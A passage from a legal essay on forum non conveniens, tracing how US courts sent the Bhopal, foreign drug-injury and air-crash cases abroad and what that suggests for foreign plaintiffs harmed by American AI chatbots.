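India's government disagreed with Keenan about India's interest, much as British Columbia now disagrees with OpenAI about the province's interest. Krishnan argues more generally that several of Keenan's assumptions lacked support in 1986 and are even weaker now.

### The conditions and the appeal

Keenan dismissed the cases in May 1986 on three conditions. Union Carbide had to:

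1. accept the jurisdiction of the Indian courts and give up any defense based on time limits;
2. pay any Indian judgment that survived appeal there, as long as the proceedings met the minimal requirements of due process (basic procedural fairness);
3. give the plaintiffs as much access to its evidence as American rules would.

The appeal went to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. By then India's government had changed its position and wanted to litigate in India. In January 1987 the court upheld the dismissal and the first condition but struck out the other two, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India* (1987).

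The appeals judges thought the promise to pay was unnecessary because New York law already required courts to recognize foreign money judgments, with certain exceptions. They also worried that the words "minimal requirements of due process" might suggest a lower standard than American courts normally apply. Union Carbide, which had argued that Indian courts were adequate, also wanted Keenan to monitor those courts and step in if they treated it unfairly. The appeals judges refused because he had no power over the cases once he had dismissed them.

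The judges rejected the condition on evidence because they held that both sides should have equal access. Under the condition, Union Carbide would have had to open its files under American rules while getting only the narrower access to its opponents' evidence that Indian law allowed.

That ruling was fair to Union Carbide, but it upheld the dismissal while removing a condition that Keenan had partly relied on to justify it. He had imposed the condition because he recognized that Indian procedure might limit the victims' access to proof. He also relied on it when he weighed the location of the evidence, saying that the plaintiffs could get any American records they needed.

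### From $3.3 billion to $470 million

India sued Union Carbide in the district court in Bhopal in September 1986 for about $3.3 billion. An Indian court temporarily restrained the company's dealings but lifted the order after Union Carbide agreed to keep enough assets to pay a judgment (U.S. Court of Appeals, Second Circuit, 1987, in a footnote).

The government feared the victims would wait years for money, so it asked for interim relief, a payment before trial. In December 1987 the Bhopal judge ordered Union Carbide to deposit 3.5 billion rupees, then about $270 million. The state's High Court cut this to 2.5 billion rupees the following April. Both sides appealed to the Supreme Court of India.

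While those appeals were pending, the parties settled the whole case, "possibly with a little nudge from the Court", as the Supreme Court of India later put it in *Union of India & Ors. Versus M/S. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023). In February 1989 the court approved a payment of $470 million, about 14 percent of what India had claimed, to end all civil and criminal proceedings. By then, more than four years after the leak, the courts had got no further than interim relief. Galanter had warned of this pattern of appeals on preliminary points.

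The main reason the court gave was that thousands of destitute people urgently needed money to survive. Justice Ranganath Misra added another reason in a 1991 judgment upholding the settlement. Union Carbide's assets in India were worth about 1 billion rupees (roughly $66 million at the 1989 exchange rate), so India would have had to collect anything above that in American courts. Union Carbide could have attacked an Indian judgment there as a denial of due process, because the judgment would have rested on absolute liability, a rule even tougher on companies than American strict liability.

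The Second Circuit had treated this risk as too small to need a condition. Keenan's version of the promise would have helped India only partly, since it also excluded judgments that fell short of due process. But it would have been a commitment to pay that India could have cited in the negotiations.

The 1991 ruling also changed the deal by restoring the possibility of criminal proceedings and holding that the Indian government should make up the difference if the settlement fund ran out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Court Affirms Bhopal Deal but Lifts U.S. Firm's Immunity*, the earlier criminal proceedings had included a charge of culpable homicide against Union Carbide's former chairman, Warren Anderson.

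### What a victim received

Dividing $470 million by the 573,485 claims that India had counted by October 2022 gives an average of about $820 each. The court had planned different amounts for different losses. Its estimates of how many people belonged in each group were badly wrong, according to figures from the Supreme Court of India. Dollar amounts use the 1989 exchange rate.

| Type of claim | Number assumed in 1989 | Number by October 2022 | Average planned in 1989 |
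|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 3,000 | 5,479 | $15,400 |
| Most severe injuries | 2,000 | 23 | $26,500 |
| Permanent disability | 30,000 | 5,125 | $5,500 |
| Temporary disability | 20,000 | 34,343 | $3,300 |
| Minor injury | 50,000 | 527,727 | $1,300 |
| Lost property or livestock | 100,000 | 788 | $700–1,000 |

Minor injuries make up 92 percent of the claims, which is the main reason the average is so low. They also account for most of the extra money India later said the fund needed. If officials wrongly classed lasting illness as minor, as survivors' groups have long argued, the table understates both the harm and the shortfall.

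Janata Weekly's *Why Victims of the 1984 Bhopal Gas Tragedy* explains that the fund stayed in a dollar account and grew from 7.1 billion rupees in 1989 to more than 30 billion by 2004, thanks to interest and a weaker rupee. The first round of awards used only about half of that. In 2004 the Supreme Court ordered the government to share out the rest among the same victims. The two payments average about 52,000 rupees per claim, but the second came some 20 years after the leak, when prices were much higher.

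The same article argues that each victim received less than a fifth of what the settlement promised. The 1989 court did assume only 105,000 deaths and injuries, fewer than a fifth of the eventual number. But it also planned large payments for 30,000 permanently disabled people, and officials later recognized only about 5,000 such cases. The fraction therefore reflects how far the court underestimated the number of victims, but it is a poor estimate of what any one of them lost.

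### Attempts to reopen the case

In 1990 two groups of victims filed class actions in Texas state courts. They argued that India's government had a conflict of interest as part owner of UCIL, that it had not told them about the settlement in time, and that they had no chance to opt out. The defendants had the cases moved to federal court, where they came before Judge Keenan, who dismissed them.

The Second Circuit affirmed for a different reason. In *Bi v. Union Carbide Chemicals and Plastics Company Inc*, Judge Jon Newman (1993) held that the victims had no standing, or right to sue, because the Bhopal Act had given that right to their government. He wrote that American courts will not judge a recognized democracy's choice to represent all the victims of a disaster on its own soil. Anyone unhappy with the settlement had to object in India. Indian judges had already excused the lack of notice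 about the settlement, reasoning that people who knew about it had argued adequately against it.

Keenan kept hearing Bhopal cases until 2014, including cases about pollution from the site, partly because local court rules let a judge take new cases related to his old ones. Krishnan counts 16 further rulings after 1986 and finds that the plaintiffs ultimately won none of them.

In 2010 India's government asked the Supreme Court of India to make Union Carbide's side add to the settlement payment. It did not want the settlement set aside, because that would have revived the original lawsuit. By 2022 it was demanding between 122 and 140 billion rupees (very roughly $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion), depending on how it adjusted for time.

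In March 2023 the court rejected the government's plea for more compensation. A settlement could be set aside only for fraud, and the government had alleged none, according to DW's *India: Court rejects extra redress for Bhopal gas victims*. The judges complained that the government had given no reason for "raking up this issue after two decades", according to The Independent's *India's top court rejects govt plea seeking more compensation*. The government had supported the settlement when victims challenged it, and had opposed their later attempts to reopen it. The Leaflet reported that India's central bank still held unspent settlement money, which the judges thought would cover any remaining claims. Survivors' organizations called the decision a "judicial assault on the rights of victim survivors".

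### How much to blame on the dismissal

Keenan's ruling may have cost the victims less than the difference between the $470 million and what an American jury might have awarded. The jury might never have reached a verdict, and Keenan thought that Indian law would probably govern the claims even in New York. The plaintiffs would also have had to show that a parent company was responsible for a plant its subsidiary ran. No court decided that question for the leak, but *Union Carbide Corp. Not Liable for Property Damage From 1984 Bhopal Leak* (Krainin and Zorn, 2016) reports that Union Carbide won on a similar point in a later case about waste from the site.

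The settlement talks are better evidence. While the American cases were still alive, the private lawyers were negotiating a $350 million deal, which India's government firmly opposed. With three years of interest at 10 percent, $350 million would become about $466 million, so the deal India accepted in 1989 was almost the same as the one it had rejected. The dismissal did not obviously reduce what Union Carbide paid.

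That comparison probably understates the effect, though. Union Carbide made its earlier offer when it had a good chance of getting the cases dismissed, and it would have offered less for that reason. If Keenan had denied the motion, the company would have faced American discovery and perhaps a jury, and it might have offered much more.

Other losses had causes within India. Parliament took away the victims' right to run their own cases. The government agreed to the settlement, the court approved it using bad estimates, and officials took many years to pay it out. An American judge could have avoided some of this, but he could not have made India's government a better representative of its citizens. The dismissal can more fairly be blamed for weakening India's bargaining position, because the government then had to sue where the company had few assets, with less access to the company's files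 and no promise that the company would pay.

### How many dismissed claims continue abroad

The Bhopal claims were unusual because they continued after dismissal. The plaintiff was a national government that could pay for its own lawyers, and the disaster was too large for anyone to abandon the claims. An ordinary claimant whose case is dismissed on forum grounds may have nobody willing to take it further.

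The most often cited figures come from a survey in Robertson (1987), *Forum Non Conveniens in America and England*. David Robertson, a law professor at the University of Texas, asked plaintiffs' lawyers what had happened after American courts dismissed their cases, and heard back about 55 injury cases and 30 commercial ones. Citing this survey, Cassandra Burke Robertson (2010) writes in *Transnational Litigation and Institutional Choice* that only 18 percent of the injury plaintiffs and 20 percent of the commercial ones filed again abroad. Others, including a Texas Supreme Court judge in a 1990 case about Costa Rican farmworkers, cite it as showing that fewer than 4 percent of the cases reached trial in a foreign court.

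The two versions are compatible because one counts new lawsuits and the other counts trials. In a sample of 85 cases, they would mean about 16 new lawsuits and about three trials, so a few more replies could have changed the percentages noticeably.

Who replied may also have skewed the results. Lawyers may have been more likely to answer if they were angry about a dismissal, or less likely if they had lost touch with a client who later sued at home with a local lawyer. A plaintiff who didn't file again may still have been paid, since some cases settle after dismissal. The survey is also almost 40 years old. Since then, English courts have become more open to foreign victims of English companies, and investors have begun to fund some large claims in return for a share of the winnings.

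The survey supports the view that dismissal usually ends the lawsuit. It can't show that dismissal caused good claims to fail, because judges tend to dismiss cases with weak links to the United States, and some of those would have failed anywhere.

The Supreme Court in *Piper* relied on the opposite worry, that American courts would be flooded with lawsuits without the doctrine, and Keenan repeated it. Whytock (2022), in *Transnational Litigation in U.S. Courts*, tested this claim with data on about 8 million civil actions filed in federal trial courts since 1988. Transnational diversity cases, the main route by which disputes between Americans and foreigners reach federal court, made up a small share of all cases. Their level had fallen overall, and American plaintiffs had filed most of them. Lawsuits by foreign residents under federal law were also few and not rising.

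These results make it hard to defend the doctrine by citing a rise in foreign plaintiffs. But they don't show how many foreigners would sue if judges stopped dismissing their cases, because the doctrine may deter some of them from filing. The data also leave out state courts, where a foreigner suing a California developer might well prefer to file.

In an earlier study of published federal decisions, Whytock found that judges granted roughly half of forum non conveniens motions, and more than that when the plaintiff was foreign. Published decisions are not a random sample, and the rate leaves out victims who never sued. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 foreign victims approach American lawyers, who turn away 80 because they expect a dismissal. If judges dismiss half of the 20 cases filed, the measured rate is 50 percent, but the doctrine has kept 90 of the 100 victims out of American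 courts.

No study reliably counts the people in that larger group. For someone like Njeri, the invented patient in Nairobi, finding a lawyer who will take her case may matter more than how judges rule on the motions that reach them.

### A chemical plant and a chatbot

Union Carbide could point to an Indian company that ran the plant, employed the workers and kept the records. When someone in Nairobi asks a developer's own chatbot about her medicines, there is often no such local company. The developer trained and tested the model, wrote its safety rules, and can change or withdraw it from San Francisco. Even if the answer came from a data center in another country, the technicians there did not decide how the model would respond.

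This removes much of what persuaded Keenan about liability, although the medical evidence would still be in Kenya. His argument about regulation would also be weaker in a country that had never licensed or inspected the model.

Open models are closer to the Bhopal pattern, in which Union Carbide supplied a basic design and Indian engineers turned it into a working plant. In Tran's example of a Southeast Asian medical chatbot built on Llama, Meta could argue that the local start-up chose the use, made the changes and holds the records. A local hospital that builds a chatbot on a model running on the developer's systems falls in between. The hospital writes the instructions and knows the patients, but only the developer can explain the model.

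A developer without a local operator can stress the role of others instead. OpenAI has done this in the Tumbler Ridge cases with British Columbia's police, schools and mental-health services, though none of them ran ChatGPT.

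## Foreign patients suing American drug makers

A medicine resembles an AI model more closely than a pesticide plant does. One company designs and tests it, mostly in one country, and sells the same product around the world. The company's files at headquarters show what it knew about the risks, but the proof of injury is wherever the patient lives. Unlike a chatbot, a drug needs government approval and a label in the local language in nearly every country where it is sold. American judges have relied heavily on those approvals when dismissing foreign patients' suits in favor of courts in their home countries.

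### Three groups of patients

British families filed 12 lawsuits against the American company Richardson-Merrell over Debendox, a morning-sickness drug sold in the United States as Bendectin. They said the drug had caused serious birth defects in their children and that the company had hidden bad results from animal tests. A federal judge in Ohio dismissed the cases in 1982, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissals in *Dowling v. Richardson-Merrell, Inc.* (1984).

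Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx worldwide in September 2004, after a clinical trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Judge Eldon Fallon in New Orleans oversaw about 5,700 of the resulting cases, including class actions for patients in 11 foreign countries and one for every Vioxx user in the world. Merck asked him to dismiss all the foreign class actions. He began with the French and Italian ones and dismissed them in *In Re Vioxx Products Liability Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2006).

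The third group, about 600 Argentines with hemophilia or their families, alleged that Bayer and other manufacturers had failed to remove HIV from the donated blood they used to make a clotting treatment. Judge Richard Posner upheld the dismissal of their case in the Seventh Circuit's *Abad v. Bayer Corp* (2009). British hemophiliacs had already lost in the same courts, as the trial judge recalled in *In re Factor VIII*.

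### American evidence, foreign patients

Much of the evidence for all three groups was in the United States. A lawyer for the Debendox families estimated that at least 80 percent of the trial testimony would depend on American witnesses and documents. The Ohio court was already handling more than 100 American lawsuits over the same drug, so the families asked why they should have to prove everything again in Britain. The appeals court answered that the American cases concerned a drug approved and sold in the United States, while the British cases would require the judge to apply foreign law.

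The French and Italian patients tried to add an allegation that Merck had made, in New Jersey, "each and every decision" about developing and selling Vioxx. Fallon refused because the allegation would not have changed the result. He accepted that some important evidence was at Merck's headquarters. But each claim also depended on the patient's medical history and on what their doctor had read about the risks, and that evidence was in France or Italy.

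This reasoning is sound when causation is in doubt, as it often was with Vioxx, because many people have heart attacks without taking any drug. It gives less weight to what Merck knew and when, a question all the patients shared. If a foreign claimant can allege that every decision was made in America and still lose, she needs to show why her medical evidence will be simple or easy to bring to trial.

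In *Abad*, the judge let the plaintiffs finish collecting the manufacturers' evidence before he ruled on the forum motion. By then they had a database of 12 million documents in Chicago, and they argued that translating the documents into Spanish would be a huge burden. Posner replied that nobody would give a court 12 million documents. He would have given substantial weight to a realistic estimate of how many documents the plaintiffs needed and what the translation would cost, but they had not provided one.

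That sequence let the plaintiffs take the American evidence to Argentina, which the Bhopal victims had no guarantee of being able to do. But it also made Chicago look less convenient, because the only evidence left to collect was in Argentina. A foreign victim of an AI system should probably still ask for the same sequence, since she may lose the forum motion anyway and would then at least have the developer's documents.

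### The foreign regulator's interest

The Sixth Circuit thought the public-interest factors in the Debendox cases were "not even close". British companies had made the drug under British licenses, and the British drug safety committee had never asked them to change the drug's formula. The court said that in a regulated industry, the country where the injury happens has a particularly strong interest in the case. It thought Britain's interest was even clearer because the families claimed that Richardson-Merrell had hidden test results from British health authorities.

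Fallon also worried that an American jury would impose its own views about safety and labeling on drugs that French and Italian regulators had approved. He thought a jury would have no good way to judge a label in a foreign language. Like the California judges in the heart valve case, he expected the many American lawsuits to deter the company without foreign ones.

The concern about overriding regulators is weaker when patients claim that the company misled those regulators. A jury that found Merck had concealed a danger would not be disagreeing with a French official who had approved the drug without knowing about the danger.

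Posner did not rely on the regulators' interest. He wrote that neither the United States nor Argentina seemed to have any interest in where the trial took place, since no official from either government had expressed a preference. That remark could help the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, because British Columbia has shown a preference for California by suing there.

Posner relied instead on the uncertainty of Argentine law, which he expected to govern the case in either country. The patients did not know which manufacturer's product had infected them. Some American courts in this situation divide liability among manufacturers by market share, but Posner could find no Argentine statute or ruling that accepted or rejected that approach. Deciding the case would therefore require making new Argentine law, which he thought an Argentine judge should do.

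The dismissals gave the patients some protection. Richardson-Merrell and Merck both had to accept the foreign courts' jurisdiction and pay any final judgment. Some of the Debendox children might have had no claim under British law for injuries before birth, so the Sixth Circuit also let them return to Ohio if a British court rejected their claims for that reason. This condition goes further than the usual return clause because it covers a claim that the foreign court hears and rejects. A claimant from a country that may not allow injury claims over software has reason to ask for the same condition.

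### Who was paid for Vioxx

In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle the American Vioxx lawsuits. There were about 47,000 plaintiffs, and JURIST's *Merck to pay $4.85B to settle all pending Vioxx lawsuits* (2007) put the average payment at about $100,000 before legal fees. According to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Merck Settles Vioxx Litigation*, the deal covered only legal residents of the United States and people who said their heart attack or stroke had happened there. This excluded patients who lived abroad and had their heart attack or stroke abroad.

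British Vioxx patients lost their American cases on July 31, 2007, when a New Jersey appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims by 95 plaintiffs, according to Duane Morris' *N.J. Court Affirms Forum Non Conveniens Dismissal of Product Liability Claims* (2007). More than 200 people then lost an appeal for public funding to sue at home, Liability Risk and Insurance's *No legal aid for Vioxx claimants* reports. Private funding was also hard to find, because British law restricted no-win, no-fee work and insurers would not back the claims, according to The Pharma Letter's *UK patients barred from US Vioxx law suits*. By March 2008, hundreds of British patients were campaigning against Merck's decision to compensate only Americans, according to LAG's *A bitter pill* (2008). Doctors had prescribed the drug to about 400,000 people in Britain.

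Canadians did better, as Merck (2012) announced an agreement to settle all their claims for a fixed amount. In Australia, Graeme Peterson won against Merck's local subsidiary in 2010, though the judge cleared the American parent of negligence (Merck, 2010). An appeals court overturned his win in 2011 because he had not proved that Vioxx caused his heart attack.

Fallon had held that France and Italy were adequate places to sue even if they lacked class actions, made losers pay the winner's legal costs and banned lawyers from working for a share of the award. Such rules may not make a court legally inadequate, but Britain's experience shows that funding rules can determine whether anyone sues. Mr. Peterson's defeat is a reason not to assume that each foreign patient lost $100,000. Under the settlement, American claimants had to show that they had taken Vioxx and had a heart attack or stroke,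 but they did not have to persuade a jury that the drug was the cause.

### The Trovan trial in Kano

In one drug case, the foreign plaintiffs kept their American lawsuit going until it settled. During a meningitis epidemic in northern Nigeria in 1996, Pfizer tested a new antibiotic, Trovan, on about 200 sick children at a hospital in Kano. Half received Trovan and half received ceftriaxone, an established drug. Five of the children given Trovan died, as did six of those given ceftriaxone.

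According to the Second Circuit's *Abdullahi v. Pfizer, Inc* (2009), the families alleged that Pfizer had not told them that the treatment was experimental or that Doctors Without Borders was offering effective treatment free at the same hospital. They also alleged that Pfizer had given the second group too little ceftriaxone so that Trovan would look better. Pfizer says that the Nigerian government approved the study, that parents consented, and that Trovan helped save lives.

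The families sued in New York in August 2001. A year later, the judge dismissed the case so that it could be heard in Nigeria instead. Another group had already sued in Kano, but that case collapsed after the first judge was removed from the bench and the second withdrew for personal reasons. The families blamed corruption. In 2003 the appeals court told the New York judge to look again at what had happened in Kano, and in 2005 he dismissed the case a second time.

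In May 2007, while the families were appealing, the Nigerian state of Kano filed criminal charges against Pfizer and sued it for more than $2 billion. Nigeria's federal government sued for $7 billion at around the same time. Pfizer then told the appeals court that it would no longer defend the dismissal on forum grounds. It said only that the new cases needed further consideration, but it would have been awkward to argue in New York that Nigeria's courts were suitable while two Nigerian governments were suing it there.

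In January 2009 the Second Circuit revived the lawsuits. It said the trial judge had been wrong to make the families prove that Nigeria was an inadequate forum, but it did not decide whether Nigeria was adequate. A plaintiff who complains of corruption or delay must first produce some evidence of it, and then the defendant must persuade the judge that the foreign court is adequate. Few foreign claimants can prove that a court system is corrupt, so this rule could matter a lot.

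Six months later Pfizer settled with Kano for $75 million (Todd, 2009, *Pfizer Settles Drug Testing Case With Nigerian State for $75 Million*). The company admitted no wrongdoing. Up to $35 million was for the children and their families, $30 million was for local health projects and $10 million was for the state's legal costs. The plaintiffs in the American lawsuit settled in February 2011 on confidential terms and joined the Kano settlement fund (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Pfizer lawsuit (re administration of experimental drug in Nigeria, filed in USA)*).

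*Pfizer settles with victims of Nigerian drug trial* (Lenzer, 2011) reports that the first four families received $175,000 each for the deaths of their children. That is more than the average American Vioxx plaintiff got, though it came 15 years after the trial. Families also had to take DNA tests, which Pfizer defended by saying that more than 500 people had claimed to have been in a study of 200. Some families dropped their claims because they feared the tests were another secret experiment.

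No one can say how much of this money the American lawsuit produced, because Pfizer also faced claims for billions of dollars in Nigeria. But the families kept up pressure in New York through two dismissals, and few injured people have lawyers who will pursue a case for a decade.

### The Alien Tort Statute after *Cisco*

Both groups of families suing in New York relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations". Hardly anyone used the law until 1980, when a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit over torture abroad. In *Abdullahi*, two of the three judges held that the families could sue under the statute because international law bans medical experiments on people who have not consented. The two judges traced the ban to the trials of Nazi doctors at Nuremberg.

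That claim would fail today. In 2013, the US Supreme Court ruled out lawsuits under the statute over conduct outside the United States, and in 2018 it ruled out those against foreign corporations. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, alleged that Cisco, a Californian technology company, had designed a surveillance system that helped the Chinese government find and torture them. On June 23, six justices held that courts may not create new kinds of claims under the statute, because that power belongs to Congress and such cases interfere with foreign policy. Three justices dissented.

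The majority did not change the law on three wrongs that lawyers recognized in the 18th century: piracy, attacks on the rights of ambassadors, and violations of safe conduct (a government's promise of protection to a traveler). None of them covers a drug trial or a surveillance system. The Court also held that a separate law, the Torture Victim Protection Act, does not let victims sue people who merely helped a torturer.

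*Cisco* does not affect someone like Njeri, the invented patient in Nairobi, because she can sue for negligence without the statute. It hurts people whose own governments use American AI tools to persecute them. They have the best argument that their home courts offer no remedy and that an American judge should therefore keep the case, but they now need a claim under ordinary state or foreign law.

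### A chatbot without a license

No country licenses general-purpose chatbots quite the way drug regulators license medicines. China comes closest, since it requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on makers of general-purpose models, but officials do not approve each model before release.

In a country with no such system, a developer loses much of the argument that succeeded in *Dowling*, along with Judge Keenan's similar argument about Indian regulators in the Bhopal case. The developer can reply that the country still has an interest in protecting its patients and that its negligence law sets a standard even without a license. That is fair, but it applies to almost any injury abroad, and judges gave the foreign country's interest extra weight when the product was regulated.

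The drug cases apply more directly to AI products that need approval, such as software that reads medical scans. They could also apply where governments test models by agreement, as Britain's AI Security Institute does with some models before release. If a developer hid a dangerous result from the institute and a British user was hurt, the developer could cite *Dowling* to argue that the deception gave Britain a stronger interest in the case.

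Developers can also make a model look more local by changing its warnings, crisis-line numbers or rules about forbidden topics to suit a country's laws, much as Merck wrote different labels for France and Italy. Merck said that its French and Italian subsidiaries had helped make decisions about sales and marketing. A developer with a policy team in Paris could make a similar claim, but this would be harder for one whose staff in San Francisco write the rules for every country.

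The language of a chatbot's answers can count for or against hearing a case in California. A Californian jury would need a translator to judge whether an answer in Swahili was misleading. But if the complaint is that the developer never tested the chatbot's medical advice in Swahili, the witnesses are the people who decided what to test. A chatbot case also has no prescribing doctor who read a local label, so it may need fewer foreign witnesses than a drug case.

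Posner's argument in *Abad* may be the hardest to answer, because it does not depend on a regulator. Courts in most countries have not decided whether a chatbot is a product or who is responsible for its mistakes, so a developer can argue that a foreign judge should be the first to settle those questions under foreign law. Njeri's lawyers would do better to base her claim on ordinary negligence, which Kenyan courts have applied for decades, and to bring an expert who can show that the case requires no new Kenyan law.

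## Foreign families suing American aircraft makers

After an airliner crashes, the victims' families can usually sue both the airline and the manufacturer. The claim against the airline falls under a treaty that lists the countries where they can sue. The claim against the manufacturer falls under ordinary tort law, and a judge can dismiss it for forum non conveniens, as in *Piper*. The manufacturer's position is much like an AI developer's, because it designed the product in one country and somebody else was using it in another when people died.

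### The airline and the manufacturer

The Montreal Convention of 1999 covers most international flights. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Pierre-Louis v. Newvac Corporation* (2009), a case about a crash in Venezuela, the judges quote its list of places where a family can sue the airline:

- where the airline has its legal home;
- where it has its principal place of business;
- where it has the office through which it sold the ticket;
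- the passenger's destination;
- the passenger's permanent home, if the airline flies there.

The airline has to pay for a death or injury, up to a limit, even if it did nothing wrong. In December 2024 that limit rose to 151,880 special drawing rights (a little over $200,000), a unit set by the International Monetary Fund. Above the limit, the airline owes any further proven losses unless it shows that it was not negligent or that someone else was entirely to blame. Punitive damages are not available.

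The Montreal Convention covers only passengers' claims against airlines, so families can still bring an ordinary lawsuit against the aircraft's maker. Nuclear liability treaties, by contrast, place all liability on the plant's operator. Families have good reason to sue the maker because they can ask for an American jury and the maker may have much more money than the airline.

### MH370

Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370 disappeared on March 8, 2014, while flying from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. Relatives filed 40 lawsuits in American federal courts against the airline, its insurers and Boeing, which had built the plane in Washington State. Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson, now a US Supreme Court justice, dismissed them all in November 2018, describing the disappearance as "at its core, a Malaysian tragedy" (quoted in Nemsick 2018).

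The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of the families' claims in *In re Air Crash Over the Southern Indian Ocean* (2020). The families' main weakness was that nobody knew why the plane had gone down. Malaysian-led investigators did not find the cause in their 449-page report, but they thought human interference or error more likely than a fault in the aircraft. The families therefore could not point to a bad decision at Boeing, and the airline staff, air traffic controllers and cargo shippers whom investigators had interviewed were in Malaysia. Boeing might also have been unable to bring into an American case the airline, which had belonged largely to the Malaysian state and was probably immune.

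One of the plaintiffs, Thomas Wood, was an American suing over the death of his American brother. Judge Jackson gave his choice of court the greatest possible deference and still dismissed his case. Courts give less deference to a foreign plaintiff's choice, so foreign relatives had little chance of avoiding dismissal.

Some of the families told the appeals court that damages against Boeing in Malaysia would be too small to make a trial there realistic. The judges refused to consider this argument because the families had not raised it before Judge Jackson. Boeing had agreed to accept the jurisdiction of Malaysian courts and to supply its evidence there. But when the appeals court ruled, none of the lawsuits in Malaysia named Boeing, though they covered 77 of the 88 victims in the American cases. The families may have thought that a claim against Boeing was worth too little in Malaysia, or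 that they couldn't prove one anywhere.

Holland & Knight (2020), a law firm, notes that American judges have dismissed many lawsuits over foreign air crashes even when an American manufacturer was involved.

### The West Caribbean crash

In August 2005 a West Caribbean Airways charter flight from Panama to Martinique, a French island, crashed in Venezuela. All 152 passengers, who lived in Martinique, died along with the eight crew. Because a Florida company, Newvac, had chartered the plane, the Montreal Convention allowed the families to sue in either Florida or Martinique, and they chose Florida.

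A federal judge there dismissed the case in 2007 in favor of the courts in Martinique. The families argued that the treaty gave them the choice of court. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, ruled in 2009 that the treaty leaves "questions of procedure" to the court hearing the case, and that forum non conveniens is one of them. The defendants had also admitted liability in Martinique and waived the treaty's limits on damages, so the families only had to prove their losses, and that evidence was in Martinique. Relatives of the crew had sued separately over alleged defects in the aircraft, and a trial judge let that case stay in Florida.

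One family, the Baptes, then sued in Martinique but argued that the French courts had no jurisdiction. They lost twice, but in December 2011 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, agreed with them. It held that the treaty gives the choice of country to the claimant alone, and that no national rule of procedure can override that choice. Since the family had chosen Florida, the French courts could not hear the case.

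The Baptes took this ruling back to Florida, where the judge refused to reopen their case. The Eleventh Circuit upheld that decision in *Galbert v. West Caribbean Airways* (2013). It blamed the family for never telling the judge, when he was considering the dismissal, that the French courts might be unavailable. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December. Courthouse News concluded that the family apparently had no court left in which to sue the airline.

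French and US courts read the same treaty in opposite ways, and no international court can settle the disagreement. In *French, US Courts Battle Over West Caribbean 708*, Green and Pounian trace the disagreement to the treaty's drafting. The American delegate wanted the treaty to expressly permit forum non conveniens, the British delegate thought it gave claimants an absolute choice, and the drafters left the question undecided.

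The Baptes did much to cause this outcome by asking the French court to refuse their case. Green and Pounian, who represent crash victims, doubt that the court would have refused it otherwise, and many other families settled in Martinique. The case is therefore weak evidence that courts turn away people who are willing to sue in either place.

But a claimant can also be shut out of both courts unintentionally. Some countries have "blocking statutes", under which their courts refuse a case that a foreign judge has sent to them. In a lawsuit over events at a Guatemalan banana plantation, a Guatemalan court declined the case under such a law, and the Eleventh Circuit again refused to reopen the American case because the plaintiffs had not mentioned the law earlier. A person harmed by an AI system in a country with a blocking statute should raise it when the developer first asks for dismissal,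 and request that any dismissal include a clause letting her return to the American court.

### Lion Air and the threat of a forum motion

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. According to Fortune (2026), a flight-control system on each plane repeatedly forced the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. Families sued Boeing in federal court in Chicago, where the company was then based.

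The Lion Air flight was domestic, so the Montreal Convention did not apply. Less than two months after the crash, Boeing told the court it would seek a forum non conveniens dismissal "as soon as possible", according to News Sniffer's *Boeing Aims to Move Victim Lawsuits Abroad*. Boeing had a good chance of success. Holland & Knight (2011) describes an earlier ruling by a judge in the same court that left Indonesian families to sue at home over another Indonesian crash. Free Malaysia Today's *Boeing's Lion Air crash lawsuits may move to Indonesia* (2019) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin told the families' lawyers that "the law is pretty favourable to move this case".

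Boeing settled most of the claims before the judge could rule. Air Freight News reported that the company had resolved claims for 171 of the 189 people on board, and only one case was still open by the end of March 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The terms are confidential, but Reuters reported in 2019 that families in the first settlements would get at least $1.2 million each.

Without a settlement, the families risked having to sue in Indonesia, and Boeing risked having to hand over internal records about the MAX. A few families did not settle. Courthouse News reported that a judge dismissed some of their claims as barred by a US statute on deaths at sea and sent the rest to a trial without a jury.

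### What Boeing gave up after the Ethiopian crash

In November 2021 Boeing made a deal with all but two of the Ethiopian Airlines families. AviationPros reports that the company admitted the plane had an unsafe condition that caused the families' losses, and said it did not blame the pilots or anyone else. It also agreed not to try to move overseas families' cases to their home countries, where damages would be far lower. The *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2021) made Boeing liable under Illinois law for all the compensatory damages the families could prove. The same terms applied whatever the victim's nationality.

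In return, the families gave up punitive damages and agreed to stop gathering evidence about Boeing's fault, so Boeing's executives no longer had to answer the lawyers' questions under oath.

Boeing's promise about forum was essential because admitting liability can make dismissal more likely. In the West Caribbean case, once the defendants had accepted liability, the only evidence that mattered was in the victims' home country. Without the promise, Boeing could have made the same argument for dismissing claims by families in Kenya or Ethiopia.

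But it applied only to this crash. When Boeing later sought to have a separate lawsuit dismissed on forum grounds, the plaintiffs' brief in *Wragge et al v. The Boeing Company* (2022) quoted the company's earlier statement that the Illinois federal court was "a proper and convenient forum".

Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate whose great-niece Samya Stumo died in the crash, called the deal "a collective slap on Boeing's wing". He objected that insurers would pay the compensation, whereas Boeing itself would have had to pay punitive damages. The criticism is serious if lawsuits are meant to change a company's conduct. But the deal was still very good for a family that might otherwise have had to sue in Nairobi or Addis Ababa.

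### The verdicts

Nearly all of these families also settled on secret terms, many of them just before a trial, according to PBS. Juries in Chicago decided three claims in 2025 and 2026, and had only to set the amount of compensation:

| Verdict | Victim | Award |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Shikha Garg, an Indian consultant for the United Nations | $28.45 million |
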